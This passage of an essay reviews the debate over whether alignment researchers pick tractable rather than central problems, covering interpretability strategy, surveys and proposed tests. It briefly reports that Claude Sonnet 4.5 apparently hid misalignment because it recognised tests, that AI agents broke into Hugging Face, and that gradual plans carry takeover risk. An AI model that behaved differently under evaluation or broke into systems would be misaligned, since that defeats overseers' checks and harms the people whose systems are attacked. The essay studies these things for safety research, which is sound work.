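The commenter who replied to Wentworth's post in the most detail defends most of what Carol does. The commenter argues that mathematicians and engineers routinely add an assumption or solve a simpler case first. They also need a problem precise enough to work on, such as "Remove the effect of these training examples from the model" rather than "we don't know what is going on inside the network". On this view, a field makes progress by solving well-defined problems with methods that will also be useful in a full solution, and by changing direction when a problem proves intractable or irrelevant.

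The history of Fermat's last theorem, one of the commenter's examples of a well-defined problem, gives some support to both sides. Mathematicians proved it for particular exponents long before Andrew Wiles proved it in general in the 1990s, and Ernst Kummer's nineteenth-century work on a large class of exponents led to important new algebra. These easier cases produced valuable tools, but they weren't a direct route to the full solution. Wiles completed the proof with a result about elliptic curves, which other mathematicians had already connected to the theorem, rather than by working through the remaining exponents.

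People who insist on working on a hard problem can also waste years on the wrong one. Alignment theorists disagree about which problems are central, so many of them must be mistaken. The same commenter guessed that decision theory (the study of how an ideal agent should choose) once took up about 30% of alignment researchers' time, though he invited correction. As he understood it, MIRI focused on the field partly because that was the problem it could best hire people for. If so, feasibility shaped the choice of theoretical problems too.

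Another commenter compared Wentworth with the language researchers who dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matching. Those researchers thought larger networks made no progress on meaning or understanding, but the networks achieved much more than approaches that tackled intelligence more directly. The commenter accepted that most alignment work might be poor, but pointed out that machine learning advances quickly even though most of its papers contribute nothing to general intelligence. This is a good reason not to dismiss a method because it seems shallow, but it doesn't help much with choosing among today's methods, since plenty of shallow ones also failed.

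Wentworth replied that poor work exists everywhere, but that in alignment the most popular work is poor. His test was whether a piece of work would still be relevant after the rest of the problem had been solved and other things had changed unpredictably. He thought interpretability came closest to passing, and might be on track if the field had about ten times as much time as he expected it to have. He dismissed most other experimental areas, including the study of models deliberately trained to misbehave, as useless for aligning AIs much smarter than people, but allowed that frightening demonstrations might have political value.

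Another critic who shares Wentworth's worries thought the field would eventually solve the real problems by working outwards from easy ones, but far too slowly. Someone who expects AGI in 40 years could therefore accept everything Wentworth says about the problems and still defend Bob.

### Whether experiments ground the field

Some researchers saw the move to experiments as a belated correction. Early theorists were reasoning about AIs that didn't exist yet, so they relied on analogies with evolution and on simplified agents, sometimes with unlimited computing power. Once capable neural networks arrived, researchers could test claims on real systems. One commenter called the older theory "a castle in the clouds" and thought the field's biggest mistake was waiting too long to leave it. He also suggested that newcomers find theory more fun than the drudgery of running experiments.

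Defenders of theory answered that idealisation is normal in science. Large enough neural networks can approximate a very wide range of functions, for example, and nobody rejects this standard result because real networks are finite. An idealised theory still has to be connected to real systems eventually, and critics doubt that this one has been.

Feedback also protects researchers from fooling themselves. A long abstract argument can go wrong at any step, and an experiment may expose the error within days. This protection has limits, though. When random rewards improved a Qwen model, fast feedback helped only after somebody tried other models.

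Work on today's models can also matter in itself. OpenAI's agents, which were not superintelligent, broke into Hugging Face, and a method that prevents such incidents is useful even if we learn nothing from it about later systems. A participant in the 2026 discussion objected that companies have their own reasons to fix problems this visible, so safety researchers add more by studying problems that companies can't yet see. This is reasonable advice for outside researchers, but it assumes that companies will fix visible problems well and in time.

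A safety team leader at Anthropic defended a gradual plan in that discussion, which requires, among other things, that each generation of AI doesn't take over. His critic replied that researchers have no reliable measure of how close a system is to taking over, so the plan could appear to work until it failed. Researchers might not survive such a failure, so they can't count on learning from it as they would from an ordinary failed experiment.

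### Interpretability researchers change their targets

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has given up some of the ambition that Wentworth admired in interpretability. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda and colleagues, 2025), the team explains why it no longer tries to reverse-engineer neural networks in nearly full detail. It now looks for problems whose solution would help AGI go well, and measures progress with "proxy tasks", smaller tests that researchers can run on current models.

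The team thinks the strongest reason for the change is that the new approach seems likely to have more impact. The team also says that more capable models let researchers test questions they couldn't test before, that most existing methods work poorly on the important behaviours of today's models, and that ambitious interpretability had made disappointing progress.

It uses sparse autoencoders, the networks that rewrite a model's activations as features, to show why proxy tasks matter. The team spent much of 2024 working on them and measured how accurately they reproduced activations with few active features, but nobody knew how much a slightly lower error mattered. The team learned more by testing them on a task. It had predicted that detectors built from features would work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The team then reduced its investment in sparse autoencoders, though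 it didn't call them worthless, because they remained useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for.

Nanda's team takes its favourite example of pragmatic work from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, apparently because it recognised that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a pattern associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The subtraction itself may have caused some of that behaviour, though Nanda's team doubts it. This fairly simple method revealed a serious weakness in the tests, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

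Nanda and colleagues want researchers to choose proxy tasks that, if solved, would convince them they had moved closer to the larger goal, rather than whatever tasks are easiest. For example, a lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could pass a benchmark but miss strategic deception. They also hold projects on toy models and GPT-2 small to a higher standard, because these models differ so much from the strongest ones. Wentworth could agree with this and still think that Nanda and colleagues' larger goals avoid the hard part of alignment.

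The team aims to find out within about two weeks whether a direction is promising, and to drop it if it isn't. If the chance of a first success is the same in every two-week period, the team loses nothing by switching to an equally promising direction. The rule does more harm when the early months produce only understanding that leads to results later, as Alice's early months might have. The team allows more time when experiments take longer, and lets researchers try a new approach to the same problem. It also accepts that its method may miss some breakthroughs, and wants part of the field to keep doing open-ended research.

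Nanda and colleagues think researchers already do too much curiosity-driven work because they enjoy it, while Wentworth thinks they do too much easy work because it brings results and funding. Both could be right about different groups, or about the same group, since studying GPT-2 small is enjoyable and quickly produces papers. Neither counts how many people work in each way, and Nanda's team says the balance is hard to judge.

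They answer "Maybe?" to the objection that they are just giving up, because they have given up on complete reverse-engineering but not on making AGI go well. A commenter on their piece worried that much of the field no longer aims to solve misalignment, and that newer researchers might never learn that such an aim was possible. He doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would change the world. Another researcher replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, and that many people don't believe we must understand intelligence from first principles to reduce the risk.

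Leo Gao defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that understanding a model's mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really going on, and he points to progress in finding simpler circuits that faithfully describe a network's behaviour. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a position between Gao's and Nanda's, arguing that each is right about something important but has also missed something.

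*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that proxy tasks select for whatever work performs best on them, whether or not it produces understanding, because interpretability methods have to compete with simpler ones that never look inside the model. Nanda's team has a partial answer, which is that a proxy task can test understanding directly. Researchers can predict what a change inside the model will do and then check, or try to find an objective that somebody else has hidden in the model.

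### What anyone has counted

Most of the evidence about how alignment researchers choose problems comes from personal impressions. One commenter had met between 100 and 200 people in AI safety over about two years and thought the vast majority were doing comfortable, tractable work. Another said that nearly all the alignment researchers he knew claimed to be working on the big problem, and that about 90% of them were doing work that looked good for solving it. The two commenters may know different people or disagree about what good work looks like. Neither says why those researchers chose their projects.

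Figures from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, are evidence against Wentworth's account of recruitment, in which student clubs are the main source. Only about 20% of participants in the last four or so rounds were undergraduates, and about half of those accepted were already working professionals. In the latest application round, personal recommendations, posts on X, courses and two websites each brought in more applicants than student safety groups did. However, MATS is only one programme, and some of the professionals may have joined a student club years earlier. Another commenter observed that alignment already employs dozens of people with doctorates in physics or machine learning. If most of them are streetlighting too, technical skill alone isn't enough to prevent it.

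*Expert Survey* (2025) asked 53 specialists to rate the importance and tractability of 105 areas of AI safety and security research, then ranked the areas by the product of the two scores. Six of the top ten involved better tests for dangerous capabilities. Monitoring AI agents, for example, scored 4.67 out of 5 for importance and 4.22 for tractability. These experts evidently consider the practical areas important as well as tractable, which goes against the idea that researchers knowingly settle for unimportant work.

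The scoring favours tractable areas, though. A problem with the highest importance and the lowest tractability gets 5 points, while one rated 3 on both gets 9. A five-point scale also can't show that one problem matters 100 times as much as another. Apparently only nine people rated agent monitoring, and four rated tests of hacking ability. The experts may also have come through the selection Wentworth describes, in which case most would have built their careers on problems that yield results.

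AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that alignment researchers generally didn't think current work was on track to solve alignment or covered the plausible approaches well. So Wentworth's dissatisfaction is common inside the field. The survey doesn't show that researchers chose badly, though, because someone can think the field neglects important approaches and still have good reasons for their own project.

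### Evidence that could settle parts of the dispute

A training programme could test Wentworth's explanations by following all its newcomers for several years, including those who leave. It would record what they first wanted to study, when they changed topic, what results they had, and who funded them. If selection is the main cause, many would start on hard problems and leave after failing to get results. If flinching is the main cause, they would switch within weeks, before any funder had reacted. People who choose easier problems for good reasons should be able to say beforehand what would make them abandon a project, and should abandon it if that happens.

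Funders could also randomly assign some researchers to two-year grants that don't require early results, and others to the usual short grants. If those with longer grants attempted many more hard problems, incentives would be a large part of why researchers choose easier ones. If they chose the same problems as everyone else, their beliefs, abilities or reluctance would matter more. Critics and defenders would first have to agree on which problems count as hard, and judges who didn't know which grant each person had could then assess the work.

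Building on Wentworth's test of generality, researchers could check whether the easy work was worth doing by applying alignment methods developed on 2023 models, with as few changes as possible, to models released years later. If most methods kept working as models became more capable, critics should think better of research on convenient models. If the methods repeatedly failed, their defenders should stop presenting them as steps towards aligning much stronger systems. Soares probably wouldn't change his mind if the methods kept working, because he expects the important failure to come later, with little more warning than we already have.

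The theorists' claim to see a way into the hard problems is easier to check. Wentworth had praised ILIAD, a theory conference, because many attendees were making progress. Half a year after the conference, one commenter asked what had come of it. Independent reviewers could compare the participants' work over the next few years with that of experimentalists with similar funding. The theorists' case would be especially persuasive if a theoretical result correctly predicted how a new model would behave where experimenters had guessed wrong.
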